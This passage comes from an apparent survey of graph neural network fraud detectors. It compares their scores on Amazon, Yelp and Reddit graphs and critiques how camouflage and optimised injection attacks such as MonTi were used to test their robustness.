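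On Amazon, Grad's AUROC was 0.979, against 0.978 without the generated links and 0.970 for a network that used only the features. On Yelp, its AUROC was 0.991 and its AUPRC was 0.964, against an AUPRC of 0.638 for BWGNN. Yelp's labels come from its own filter, so these scores would mean that Grad reproduced the filter almost perfectly from 32 features and three relations, although Yelp says its software uses hundreds of signals. A gain this large needs an independent rerun, but the 2026 papers on L2IR, CAMERA and Evi-VN do not include Grad among their baselines.

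Guo and colleagues' detector, L2IR, uses a language model to judge whether suspicious links are misleading. The model first writes a profile of each user, comparing the user's review history with those of two known fraudsters and two known honest users. A preliminary GNN then scores every user. L2IR takes the links between users scored above 0.8 and users scored below 0.2, keeps the 4,000 with the largest score gaps, and has the language model write an audit of each. It turns the profiles and audits into extra features for CARE-GNN, which then trains partly on its own most confident predictions.

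L2IR helped most when labels were scarce. Trained on 10% of the nodes, it had an AUROC of 0.971 on Amazon and 0.892 on the graph of Yelp users, higher than the nine other detectors compared. With 40%, it reached 0.976 and 0.919, slightly below the detector of Zhuo and colleagues described earlier, which weights benign and fraudulent neighbours separately. Guo and colleagues also added L2IR's outputs to other detectors after removing half of the fraud labels. Adding them raised BWGNN's AUROC on Amazon from 0.87 to 0.97, but GraphSAGE's only from 0.74 to 0.75.

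Two design details limit what L2IR's gains show. The 4,000 audits cover about one in 900 of Amazon's links, and a fraudster who has fooled the preliminary GNN is audited only through a link to a user the GNN already rates as suspicious. On Amazon, the language model's input also includes each review's helpfulness score, and helpful votes define the labels, so part of L2IR's success there may come from input that is close to the labels.

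CAMERA uses no labels to detect fraud disguised in the text itself, such as a planted review that reads like ordinary criticism. A language model converts each node's text into a vector. Three expert modules measure how far the node deviates from its neighbours, from a compressed reconstruction of typical text, and from the average of the whole graph. Training minimises these deviations. Because most nodes are honest, the network mainly learns to reproduce honest patterns, and the nodes with the largest remaining deviations get the highest fraud scores.

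*CAMERA* scores far lower than detectors trained on labels. It reports an AUROC of 0.651 on Reddit, 0.631 on Amazon video reviews and 0.617 on Yelp, so a fraudster outranks an honest node in fewer than two-thirds of pairs. Its graphs also differ from the usual ones, and its Reddit graph, for example, has 18,574 nodes instead of 10,984. With simple word counts as the text encoding, the AUROC fell to 0.489 on Reddit and 0.399 on Yelp. Of its experts, tested singly, the one that compares a node with its neighbours did best on all four datasets, so the links were the most useful evidence even against disguised text.

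CAMERA's researchers say it works without labels, but a platform without labels would have no direct way to tell which settings were good. They trained it for 15 epochs on the Amazon videos and 1,200 on Reddit, and set the weights of its training objectives differently for each dataset. They did find that results changed smoothly with those weights.

In *Evi-VN*, Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026) start from the errors that different GNNs share. They trained 13 GNNs and marked a node as hard if enough of them misclassified it or were unsure. Hard nodes made up 18% of the accounts in a dataset of social-media bots and 29% of the reviews in YelpZip, another collection of Yelp reviews. An account that one GNN misses is therefore likely to escape others, which helps an attacker who designs an attack on a surrogate model.

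Evi-VN uses evidence from outside the graph only for these hard nodes. One model predicts which nodes are hard, and another estimates their probability of fraud from sources such as review text. Evi-VN then adds two artificial nodes to the graph, one for fraud and one for honesty, and links each hard node to one of them according to its estimated probability. Information flows only from the artificial nodes to the real ones, so the existing detector needs no redesign.

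The AUROC on YelpZip rose from 0.869 to 0.935 when a language model judged the hard reviews. When Tao and colleagues randomly shuffled the language model's scores among those reviews, the AUROC fell by only 0.0135, to about 0.92. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the system, such as the prediction of which reviews are hard and the classifier that combines all the scores.

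The table collects the AUROCs of the newer detectors. Where they trained on labels and used the standard graphs, the training share was 40%.

| Detector | Disguise it addresses | Amazon | Yelp | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFCRC | Features and links | 0.963 | 0.954 | – |
| Grad | Behaviour like that of honest users | 0.979 | 0.991 | – |
| L2IR | Links to honest users | 0.976 | 0.919 (12,024 users) | – |
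| CAMERA, no labels | Wording | 0.631 (video reviews) | 0.617 (67,395 nodes) | 0.651 (18,574 nodes) |
| Evi-VN | Errors that many GNNs share | – | 0.935 (YelpZip) | – |

### What the scores say about resistance

The same detector can score very differently from one paper to the next, even with the same dataset and training share. These are AUROCs with 40% of the nodes for training:

| Detector and dataset | Dou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *Grad* | Guo and colleagues |
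|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, Amazon | 0.753 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.752 |
| CARE-GNN, Amazon | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.958 |
| GraphSAGE, Yelp | 0.540 | 0.741 | 0.804 | different graph |
| CARE-GNN, Yelp | 0.757 | 0.785 | 0.780 | different graph |

On Amazon, CARE-GNN scores well above GraphSAGE in two papers and below it in the other two. CARE-GNN's score is fairly stable in three of the four, so most of its original lead seems to have come from weak baselines. Dou and colleagues gave every model the same number of layers and the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Papers also differ in how they treat the roughly 3,300 Amazon users without a label. Zhang and colleagues report 13.5 honest users per fraudster, which matches the data only if the unlabelled users are counted as honest.

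In *Grad*'s tests, a network that used only the features beat CARE-GNN by 0.09 on Amazon and 0.04 on Yelp. Ignoring the links is also a way to resist relation camouflage, so any detector described as resistant should at least outperform this network. BWGNN and Grad do so on Yelp. On Amazon they lead by less than 0.01, so the Amazon score is almost no evidence of how well a detector handles disguised links.

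Another difficulty is that the papers on CARE-GNN, SCFCRC, Grad and L2IR give their data splits as proportions rather than dates. With a random split, a detector that uses the labels of neighbouring reviews can draw on reviews posted weeks after the one it is judging. A platform scoring a new review has no labels from later reviews, and fraudsters may have changed their methods since its most recent labels arrived.

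When a single paper tests every detector on the same split of the Yelp data, detectors that group or contrast an account's neighbours agree with the labels much better than detectors that average all neighbours. This result is relevant to finding the kinds of spam that Yelp's filter had already caught by 2015. It cannot show how a detector would perform against fraudsters who adapt to it, because the accounts in the test data had never faced that detector.

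To measure resistance, researchers need two scores, one on the original graph $G$ and one on the graph $G'$ that results once fraudsters respond:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{AUROC}(G) - \mathrm{AUROC}(G')$$

Benchmark papers mostly report a detector's score before an attack. A detector that falls from 0.95 to 0.70 would therefore score higher on the benchmark than one that falls from 0.85 to 0.80, although the second is better for a platform that is being attacked. Even the live WeChat Pay test of Grad did not measure how far the score drops under attack.

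The published designs suggest where each detector could fail, although the papers do not test most of these cases:

| Detector | What it depends on | When that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | A node's own features, to pick its neighbours | The fraudster's features look honest |
| GAGA | Labels on neighbours | Most neighbours are new and unlabelled |
| BWGNN | Contrast between a node and its neighbours | Features match those of the neighbours |
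| SCFCRC | Links, to infer missing labels | Most links lead to honest accounts |
| Grad | Learned similarity, to draw new links | The fraudster's features look honest |
| L2IR | Review histories and a first GNN's scores | The first GNN suspects nobody nearby |
| CAMERA | Fraud being rare and unusual | Fraud is common, or its wording is ordinary |
| Evi-VN | Evidence from outside the graph | The fraudster controls that evidence too |

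Wu and Yuan (2026), in *A Novel Graph Fraud Detector via Grouped Attribute Completion*, tested detectors on simulated incomplete records by deleting 40% of all feature values at random from both the training and test data. CARE-GNN then had an AUROC of 0.877 on Amazon and 0.645 on Yelp, and BWGNN had 0.856 and 0.594. A network that did not use the links and treated the missing values as zeros scored higher than BWGNN on both datasets, with 0.865 and 0.617.

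In *Grad*'s tests on the complete data, BWGNN beat CARE-GNN by 0.09 on Amazon and 0.12 on Yelp. The two papers used different settings, so the reversal is only suggestive. The deletions were also random and affected honest users as much as fraudsters, whereas a fraudster would choose which values to change.

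## Experiments that imitate camouflage by fixed rules

Researchers can measure how much camouflage weakens a detector by disguising the fraudsters in a dataset and running the detector again. The simplest way is to apply a fixed rule, chosen without looking at how the detector works, such as giving every fraudster some features of the average honest user. Other researchers can easily repeat such a test. However, it can make the detector look stronger than it is, because a real fraudster would look for a disguise that works, and a crude rule can leave traces that real fraud doesn't have.

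### Replacing features with the honest average

Qiao and Pang ran such a test on their own detector, truncated affinity maximization (TAM), which uses no labels. TAM assumes that honest nodes resemble their neighbours more than fraudsters do, and scores a node by how little it resembles them:

$$s_v = -\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \cos(\mathbf{h}_v, \mathbf{h}_u)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v$ is the vector a GNN has learned to represent node $v$, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Training makes the vectors of linked nodes as similar as possible. Since most nodes are honest, the GNN mainly learns what honest neighbours have in common. Before aggregating, TAM removes many of the links between nodes with very different features. The final score averages the scores of twelve GNNs trained on graphs pruned to different degrees.

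Qiao and Pang picked 10%, 20% or 30% of the features at random and set the fraudsters' values for them to the average for honest nodes. Amazon has 25 features, so 30% is seven or eight. They used the reduced, single-relation versions of the Amazon and Yelp graphs.

| Features replaced | Amazon AUROC | Amazon AUPRC | Reddit AUROC | Reddit AUPRC | Yelp AUROC | Yelp AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
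| None | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.602 | 0.045 | 0.564 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 0.704 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.044 | 0.545 | 0.073 |
| 20% | 0.695 | 0.240 | 0.592 | 0.041 | 0.527 | 0.070 |
| 30% | 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.588 | 0.044 | 0.530 | 0.068 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.049 |

Qiao and Pang conclude that TAM is robust to a high level of camouflage. The AUROC did fall by only 0.023 on Amazon, 0.015 on Reddit and 0.034 on Yelp. But a detector that ranks at random has nothing to lose, so the fall should be compared with the detector's original lead over chance:

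$$\text{share of lead lost} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{0\%} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{30\%}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{0\%} - 0.5}$$

By this measure, TAM lost 11% of its performance on Amazon, 14% on Reddit and 53% on Yelp, where less than a third of the features were replaced.

TAM was a poor fit for Yelp even before the rule replaced any features. Qiao and Pang got an AUROC of 0.333 there when they scored reviews by how similar their raw features were to their neighbours'. Spam reviews therefore tended to resemble their neighbours more than honest reviews did, and reversing the ranking would give 0.667, better than TAM's 0.564. The graph links reviews by the same user, and about nine in ten neighbours of a spam review are also spam. The rule gives a spam review and its spam neighbours identical values for the replaced features, which makes them even more alike and may explain why the loss was largest on Yelp.

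TAM's loss on Reddit is barely larger than the variation between experiments without camouflage. Qiao and Pang report its score on undisguised Reddit data as 0.602 in some experiments and 0.592 in others. Their claim that TAM on disguised data still beats rival detectors on the original features holds on Amazon and Yelp but not on Reddit, where CoLA scored 0.603 and TAM scored 0.588 at 30% camouflage. They didn't disguise the data for the rivals, so it is unknown which detector would lose the most.

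The rule is also mild. It leaves at least 70% of the features untouched, and because the choice is random, the most revealing feature usually survives. It also gives all disguised fraudsters exactly the same values, whereas honest users differ from one another. *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a related rule on an artificial graph, replacing a node's feature with the average of its neighbours'. This removes the contrast that detectors such as BWGNN depend on, but it makes the disguised nodes' values cluster too closely around the mean. If honest values have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 independent neighbours has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

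### How little there is to lose on Reddit

TAM's AUPRC on Reddit, where banned users make up 3.3% of the nodes, is about 0.045. Someone working down TAM's list would find roughly one banned user in every 22 nodes, compared with one in 30 in a random order. At 30% camouflage the AUPRC fell slightly, to 0.044, but it had started only about 0.011 above the score expected from a random order.

Other detectors do little better, even with labels. In *GADBench* (2023), a benchmark of supervised detectors, an ordinary neural network that ignores the links had an AUPRC of 0.059 on Reddit, and two tree-based detectors that use averages over neighbours had 0.051 and 0.053. In *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba (2026) gave each detector 20 labelled banned users and 80 other nodes. The AUPRCs ranged from 0.031 for PC-GNN, no better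 than chance, to 0.047 for BWGNN. With full training labels, their tree-based detectors reached 0.054 to 0.068.

So the weak signal isn't specific to TAM. The features and links in this dataset probably contain little information about who was banned. An attack that hides real banned users on this graph therefore cannot reduce measured detection performance much, and a detector's apparent resistance to such an attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

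### A detector that asks whether an account fits its surroundings

Bayram and Cordy published a more varied test in October 2026. They planted four kinds of simulated attacker in the Reddit graph and compared their detector, CB-RBM, with a wide range of others. CB-RBM is a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of neural network that learns which inputs are typical. It receives the plain average of a node's neighbours as an extra input, but it has no layers that pass information along links and no learned aggregation, so it is not a GNN.

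The detector needs two lists of numbers for each node, its own features $\mathbf{v}$ and the average features of its neighbours $\mathbf{c}$, which Bayram and Cordy call its context. For features on which neighbours tend to be opposites, they flip the sign of the average. They train the network on accounts they assume to be honest and then compute the "context boost":

$$\mathrm{CB}(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_h}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}(a_j + \hat{c}_j) - \mathrm{softplus}(a_j)\Big]$$

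There are $n_h$ hidden units, 128 on Reddit. $a_j$ measures how strongly the node's own features activate unit $j$, and $\hat{c}_j$ is what the context adds. A learned gate shrinks $\hat{c}_j$ when the context looks unlike anything in the training data. The function softplus$(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$ is close to 0 for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large positive $x$.

Suppose a node's features give $a_j = 1$ and its context adds 2. The unit then contributes softplus(3) − softplus(1), or 1.74, to the boost. With $a_j = -3$, the same context contributes only 0.26. With $a_j = 1$ but the context shrunk to 0.1 by the gate, the contribution is 0.07. The boost is therefore large only when the neighbours activate the same units as the node. On Reddit, a typical honest node had a boost of 116 and a simulated attacker had 34. The detector flags nodes whose boost is below a threshold, which is set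 so that 5% of honest nodes are also flagged.

Bayram and Cordy describe the method as needing no labels, and it uses no examples of fraud. In the experiments, however, they used the dataset's labels to select honest accounts for training. To check how much this matters, they added fraudsters until these made up 10% of the training data, and the AUROC on Reddit stayed at 0.98.

### Four simulated attackers

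The four rules differ in how the attacker gets its features and its neighbours:

| Attack | The attacker's features | The attacker's neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated node | Those of a banned user | Random noise in place of a neighbour average |
| Copied features | Those of an honest user | Random noise in place of a neighbour average |
| Decoys | Those of a banned user | Its old neighbours plus 50 linked decoys, each a near-copy of an honest user |
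| Popular neighbours | Those of a banned user | Its old neighbours plus the ten honest nodes with the most links |

The 984 nodes that aren't users seem to be subreddits, and if so, the ten most popular neighbours probably are too. The last attack would then amount to posting in ten busy forums, which takes almost no effort. An average Reddit node has about 15 links, so the ten added links would make up about 40% of its neighbourhood.

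The next table gives AUROCs on Reddit. The supervised detectors trained on 166 real banned users, and the others used no fraud labels. GDN is a GNN designed for graphs whose link structure differs between training and test nodes, and the Graph Transformer learns which nodes to attend to. The four unsupervised detectors learn what ordinary nodes look like and flag nodes that differ. The cosine score needs no training and measures the angle between a node's features and its context.

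| Detector | Isolated node | Copied features | Decoys | Popular neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-RBM | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| BWGNN (supervised) | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.875 |
| GDN (supervised) | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.883 | 0.674 |
| Graph Transformer (supervised) | 0.670 | 0.607 | 0.667 | 0.828 |
| GAD-NR (unsupervised) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.773 |
| CONAD (unsupervised) | 0.977 | 0.882 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
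| OCGNN (unsupervised) | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.676 | 0.783 |
| AnomalyDAE (unsupervised) | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.818 | 0.650 |
| Cosine score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Three standard GNNs, also supervised, scored below CB-RBM on every attack. On isolated nodes, GraphSAGE scored 0.62, GAT (which learns a weight for each neighbour) 0.74 and GCN 0.82. All three scored between 0.55 and 0.58 on copied features and between 0.82 and 0.84 on popular neighbours. On decoys, GAT did best of the three, catching 67% of the attackers at the 5% threshold. The unsupervised detectors DOMINANT, CoLA and GAE all scored at least 0.90 on isolated nodes and copied features. On popular neighbours, DOMINANT scored 0.93, CoLA 0.78 and GAE 0.89.

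The isolated and copied-feature attacks use the same random context and differ only in the attacker's features, so comparing them gives the cleanest measure here of how much feature camouflage harms a GNN. GCN lost 0.25, GAT 0.15, GDN 0.11 and GraphSAGE 0.07, but GraphSAGE could not fall much further because it was already close to chance.

Most supervised GNNs scored higher on attackers that link to popular nodes than on isolated nodes, although such links are meant to hide a fraudster by dilution. This may be because the rule links every attacker to the same ten nodes, which gives the attackers similar neighbourhoods, while real fraudsters could each choose their own. This was still the hardest attack for CB-RBM, which caught 88% of the attackers at the 5% threshold, compared with 53% for DOMINANT and 42% for BWGNN.

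That 88% depends on the experimental setup. When Bayram and Cordy retrained CB-RBM on 80% of the honest nodes for a different experiment, it caught 66%. They chose 128 hidden units for Reddit because that size worked best across the four attacks. With 256 or more, their combined measure of detection and stability on the popular-neighbours attack fell from 0.81 to 0.33. A platform that doesn't know which attack is coming couldn't tune the detector this way.

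### Simulated attackers and real banned users

CB-RBM had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on all four simulated attacks. When Bayram and Cordy used it to score Reddit's real banned users in their real positions in the graph, the AUROC was 0.54, which is almost chance.

Other detectors show a similar gap. DOMINANT scored 0.56 and CoLA 0.60 in Qiao and Pang's tests on real banned Reddit users, but 0.98 and 0.94 on Bayram and Cordy's isolated nodes. The two teams used slightly different features, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The simulated attackers are much easier to find than the users Reddit banned.

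One reason is the random context. On Reddit, the average cosine between an honest node's features and its context is 0.68. Random noise with 73 features has an average cosine of 0 with any vector, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Almost any method that compares a node with its neighbours can therefore separate random contexts from honest ones, and the untrained cosine score does so perfectly. A new account on a real platform might have no neighbours or ordinary ones, but its neighbours would not average out to noise.

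The decoys have a similar weakness. Each copies a different honest user, so together they resemble the average user, which doesn't match any particular account. When Bayram and Cordy gave attackers the average honest context directly, CB-RBM caught all of them. A real ring could build decoys that resemble the account they protect, which is the obvious way to evade a detector that checks whether an account fits its neighbours. The study doesn't test this.

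Similar traces appear in another common type of benchmark, which plants abnormal nodes in graphs that contain no known fraud. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (2022) shows that one standard method, which links random nodes to each other in groups, gives each planted node about 15 links or more in citation graphs where the average is at most three. *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) shows that the size of a node's list of features or links can be enough to identify planted nodes.

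Another standard recipe for planting anomalies gives a node the features of the most different of 50 random nodes, and these features tend to have unusually large values. Across nine benchmarks with planted anomalies, Perosino and colleagues found that ranking nodes by the overall size of their feature values gave an average AUPRC of 0.256, while the best GNN they tested reached 0.228 with 20 labelled anomalies. When they repeated the recipe on nine graphs but copied features from a single random node, the AUPRC of a tree-based detector fell from 0.114 to 0.028, close to the chance level of about 0.024.

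On Yelp, the ranking of detectors in Bayram and Cordy's test reversed. They used only the relation that links reviews of the same business from the same month:

| Detector | Isolated node | Copied features | Decoys | Popular neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-RBM | 0.766 | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.982 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.986 | 0.896 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| GAT | 0.790 | 0.568 | 0.995 | 0.827 |
| GCN | 0.872 | 0.644 | 0.998 | 0.792 |

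The supervised GNNs could learn more from Yelp because it has many more labelled fraudsters and its features are more predictive of the labels. CB-RBM did worse because real spam reviews on Yelp are slightly more similar to their surroundings than honest ones are, with an average cosine of 0.306 against 0.293. GCN and GAT again lost the most when the attacker copied honest features, while GraphSAGE lost less. The GNNs' poor scores on Reddit therefore seem to come more from the weak labels there than from a general weakness against these attacks.

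### What the theorem assumes

Bayram and Cordy also prove that, under certain conditions, honest nodes have a higher average boost than attackers. Let $\Psi$ be the average for honest nodes and $\Phi$ the average for attackers. Then

$$\Psi - \Phi \ \ge\ n_h\,(\gamma - \rho_1\,\bar{u}\,M_c)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the boost per hidden unit that honest nodes are guaranteed to get from their context, and $\rho_1$ limits how much boost an attacker's context can produce. The other two terms are scales: $\bar{u}$ is the average size of the weights that read the context, and $M_c$ is the typical size of the context itself. The guarantee is only useful if the bracket is positive, so the attacker's neighbours must be unconvincing enough. The proof relies on five assumptions:

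| Assumption | On Reddit |
|---|---|
| Honest nodes resemble their neighbours on average | Average cosine of 0.68 |
| Enough hidden units respond to both an honest node and its neighbours | 122 of 128 units |
| Features and context have limited size | Typical lengths of 8.6 and 7.8 |
| An attacker's context activates the units only weakly | Depends on the attacker |
| Context raises honest nodes' boost by more than it lowers it | Holds, according to Bayram and Cordy |

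The theorem relies most on its fourth assumption, which is reasonable for a new account with no history but excludes a fraudster with convincing neighbours, the aim of relation camouflage. Real banned users on Reddit fit their neighbours slightly better than honest users do (0.71 against 0.68), so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

The theorem also concerns averages, and two groups with different averages can still overlap. Bayram and Cordy derive limits on the error rates as well, but these use a variance bound 237,000 times larger than the variance they measured on Reddit. They acknowledge that the limits can be too loose to mean anything.

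Another theorem limits how far honest users' average score can move as behaviour gradually changes. In simulations of this drift, CB-RBM's false alarm rate on Reddit rose from 5% to about 8% after 20 steps, while DOMINANT's reached 43% and GAE's 92%. This is an advantage for a platform that can't retrain often, but it depends on the links staying much the same. When Bayram and Cordy also added 30% more links between honest users, CB-RBM flagged 25% of honest nodes until they reset its threshold, which they could do without labels.

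### An attacker who can see the detector

Bayram and Cordy also ran a white-box test, which goes beyond fixed rules. The attacker uses CB-RBM's weights to calculate which small changes would raise the boost fastest. Over 50 steps, it can shift each feature of a real banned user, and each entry of the neighbours' average, by up to a budget $\epsilon$. Reddit's features have a typical size of about 1, so a budget of 0.1 is roughly a tenth of a feature's normal spread.

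On Reddit, CB-RBM's AUROC was only 0.54 when banned users had changed nothing, so the drop to 0.42 at a budget of 0.1 was fairly small. At a budget of 0.5 the AUROC was 0.07, meaning that the detector rated the honest user as more suspicious than the banned one in 93% of pairs. On a graph of Ethereum wallets, where the AUROC started higher, it fell from 0.90 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.66 at 0.5.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The simulated attacker sets the average of its neighbours' features directly, but a real one on Reddit would have to find forums or users whose features produce that average. The simulated attacker also changes the nine features that describe a node's position in the graph as if they didn't depend on the node's links. Bayram and Cordy ran the test only on CB-RBM, so it doesn't show how quickly a GNN would fail under the same attack.

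## Experiments with optimised attacks

Bayram and Cordy's last test is an optimised attack. The attacker uses the detector's own weights to search for the changes that lower the fraud scores most within a budget, rather than applying one disguise to every fraudster. Choi and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on GNN fraud detectors. Their attack, MonTi, simulates a gang that already has fraud nodes in a graph and adds new nodes to hide them.

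### The gang's objective and budget

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the gang's existing fraud nodes, $G$ the original graph and $G'$ the graph after the gang's additions. The gang solves

$$\min_{G'} \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbb{I}\big(\hat{y}_t(G') = 1\big) \quad \text{subject to}\quad |\mathcal{V}_{\text{in}}| \le \Delta,\ \ |\mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}| \le \eta$$

where $\hat{y}_t(G')$ is the label the detector gives node $t$, so the sum counts the members it still catches. $\mathcal{V}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}$ are the new nodes and links.

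The budgets $\Delta$ and $\eta$ grow with the gang's surroundings, on the reasoning that a well-connected gang has more resources. Let $B$ be the number of gang members and their direct neighbours together, and $\bar{B}$ the average of $B$ over all gangs. Let $d_{\mathcal{T}}$ be the average number of links per gang member, and $\bar{d}$ the average for the whole graph. On Yelp the budgets are

$$\Delta = \max\big(\lfloor 0.05\min(B,\bar{B}) + 0.5\rfloor,\,1\big), \qquad \eta = \Delta\cdot\max\big(\lfloor \min(d_{\mathcal{T}},\,0.5\,\bar{d}) + 0.5\rfloor,\,1\big)$$

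The average Yelp gang consists of about five fake reviews, either by the same user or of the same business in the same month. If a gang and its neighbours number 400, the attacker may add 20 reviews. These can average up to 84 links each, half as many as a typical Yelp review has, for a total of up to 1,680. The budget averages 25 new reviews and 2,120 links per gang.

The setting is black-box evasion, so the attacker uses a surrogate model to estimate how each possible addition would change the scores. Choi and colleagues tried a plain GCN as the surrogate, and also a model with the same design as the detector but different random initial weights.

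### How MonTi designs the new nodes

MonTi first collects the existing nodes within two steps of the gang. If there are more than 128, it keeps the 128 that a learned scoring function rates most useful. It then represents each gang member, each of these nearby nodes and each planned new node as a list of numbers. The lists for the new nodes start as random noise. A transformer processes all the lists together, so the design of each new node depends on the gang, its surroundings and the other new nodes.

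The finished list for each new node determines both its features and its links. One formula converts the list into feature values and keeps each value between the lowest and highest in the real graph. Another formula scores every possible link by how closely the two nodes' lists match. Each new node gets at least one link to a gang member, and the remaining links go to the highest-scoring pairs. Earlier injection attacks, such as G-NIA and TDGIA, choose features and links one after the other and give every new node the same number of links, whereas MonTi can vary the number from node to node.

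Counting caught members gives no sense of direction, because the count doesn't change until a member's label flips. MonTi therefore trains on a smoother quantity, calculated with the surrogate:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \max\big(s'_{t,1} - s'_{t,0},\,0\big)$$

Here $s'_{t,1}$ is the surrogate's fraud score for member $t$ after the additions, and $s'_{t,0}$ is the member's benign score. A member stops contributing to MonTi's objective once its benign score exceeds its fraud score. Pushing it further past the surrogate's boundary therefore doesn't improve the objective, although a wide margin would make the attack more likely to work on the real detector.

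### Results on Yelp

The table gives the share of gang members that each detector labelled benign.

| Detector | No attack | Attack designed on a GCN | Attack designed on the detector's own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.1% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 43.8% | – | 65.3% |
| GAT | 35.1% | – | 93.3% |
| CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 55.6% | 31.9% |
| PC-GNN | 59.1% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| GAGA | 28.0% | 29.6% | 37.7% |

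The detectors caught members at very different rates before the attacks, so it helps to measure each detector's loss as a percentage of the members it had been catching. Under the stronger attack in each case, CARE-GNN lost 37% of them, PC-GNN 86% and GAGA 13%. Choi and colleagues attribute GAGA's resistance to its grouping of neighbours. The new reviews have no labels, so they change only the average for unlabelled neighbours.

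GAGA's advantage did not hold when Choi and colleagues attacked detectors on a graph of 122,792 medical insurance claims. An attack designed on a GCN raised GAGA's misclassification rate from 15.7% to 27.3%, but raised the rates of CARE-GNN and PC-GNN only from 16.4% to 18.6% and from 16.2% to 19.8%, respectively.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments on Yelp, older injection attacks barely affected the fraud detectors. With a GCN as surrogate, G-NIA raised the misclassification rate to 34.8% for CARE-GNN and 63.6% for PC-GNN, while TDGIA left CARE-GNN at 30.1%. CARE-GNN would have seemed robust if they had tested only these attacks.

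MonTi also left CARE-GNN's error rate on all other test reviews almost unchanged (22.89% before the attack and 22.86% after it), so a platform that tracked only its overall error rate would not notice the attack.

Choi and colleagues conclude that GNNs designed for fraud detection are more robust than general-purpose ones. On Yelp, this depends on the surrogate model used to design the attack. When the surrogate was of the same type as the detector, the three fraud detectors lost far less performance than GraphSAGE or GAT. But when the surrogate was a GCN, PC-GNN missed 94.2% of the gang members, about the same as GAT's worst result.

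### Why CARE-GNN's low rate need not mean robustness

MonTi raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by only two points, to 31.9%, when it used CARE-GNN itself as the surrogate. With the same budget, the attack designed on a GCN raised the rate to 55.6%. The smaller increase is therefore not good evidence of robustness, because an attacker with a copy of CARE-GNN could try both attacks and use the better one.

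For a given budget, the worst case is therefore at least as bad as the most damaging attack anyone has found:

$$\text{worst-case rate} \ \ge\ \max_{a}\ \text{rate}(a)$$

where $a$ ranges over all attacks tried within that budget. This gives lower bounds of 55.6% for CARE-GNN, 94.2% for PC-GNN and 37.7% for GAGA. A better search could raise any of them, including GAGA's.

CARE-GNN's neighbour filter may explain why the search failed. A small change to a new review's features usually doesn't affect how the filter ranks neighbours, so the surrogate provides little information about which direction MonTi should search. In a GCN, every neighbour contributes, so each small change has a measurable effect. PC-GNN, which also filters its neighbours, was also harder to attack with a surrogate of its own type, while GAGA, which has no such filter, was easier to attack that way.

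This explanation doesn't fit the other datasets. On a graph of news articles, attacks designed on the detector's own type did slightly better than attacks designed on a GCN. For CARE-GNN, they reached 90.2% against 88.4%. The gap was larger on the insurance claims, at 26.8% against 18.6%. Something specific to Yelp must therefore also matter, but Choi and colleagues did not investigate what it was.

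The GCN surrogate was a poor detector on Yelp, with an AUROC of 0.58, and it missed 87.1% of the gang members before any attack. Members that the surrogate already misses contribute nothing to MonTi's training. Surprisingly, the attack still worked on better detectors, so an attacker may not need a good copy of the platform's model.

### Do larger gangs hide better?

The news graph, GossipCop-S, links articles that the same Twitter users shared, and its fraud nodes are fake news stories. A gang is a set of fake stories that one user shared, and it has about 12 stories on average. Choi and colleagues sorted the gangs by $B$, the total number of members and direct neighbours, and attacked each detector using a GCN as the surrogate model. The table shows the misclassification rate before and after the attack.

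| Members and direct neighbours | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0% → 58.7% | 54.5% → 61.6% | 16.4% → 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3% → 83.4% | 58.4% → 86.4% | 11.6% → 28.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 55.0% → 98.7% | 61.4% → 98.2% | 28.7% → 56.1% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are an especially serious threat. They suggest that CARE-GNN and PC-GNN are more exposed because they filter neighbours one at a time and don't look for groups.

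But the budget also grows with $B$. A gang in the first row may add only one article, while a gang in the last row may add at least 50, because the average budget on this graph is 52 and no gang's budget can exceed the cap set by $\bar{B}$. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a gang's size with that of its larger budget. Separating the two would require giving large and small gangs the same number of new nodes per member. $B$ is also a poor measure of how many members a gang has, since a single story that shares readers with 1,000 others would be in the last row.

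### What MonTi allows that a platform would not

MonTi can link a new review to any of the nearby reviews it has kept, but a real review's links would follow from its author, business, rating and date.

A five-member gang that adds 25 reviews can create at most 125 links between new reviews and members, and 300 among the new reviews. So about four-fifths of the average budget of 2,120 links must go to other existing reviews nearby. Those links can affect members only indirectly, and only if the detector has at least two layers. If a review with the average 168 links gained 25 new direct neighbours, they would make up 13% of its neighbourhood.

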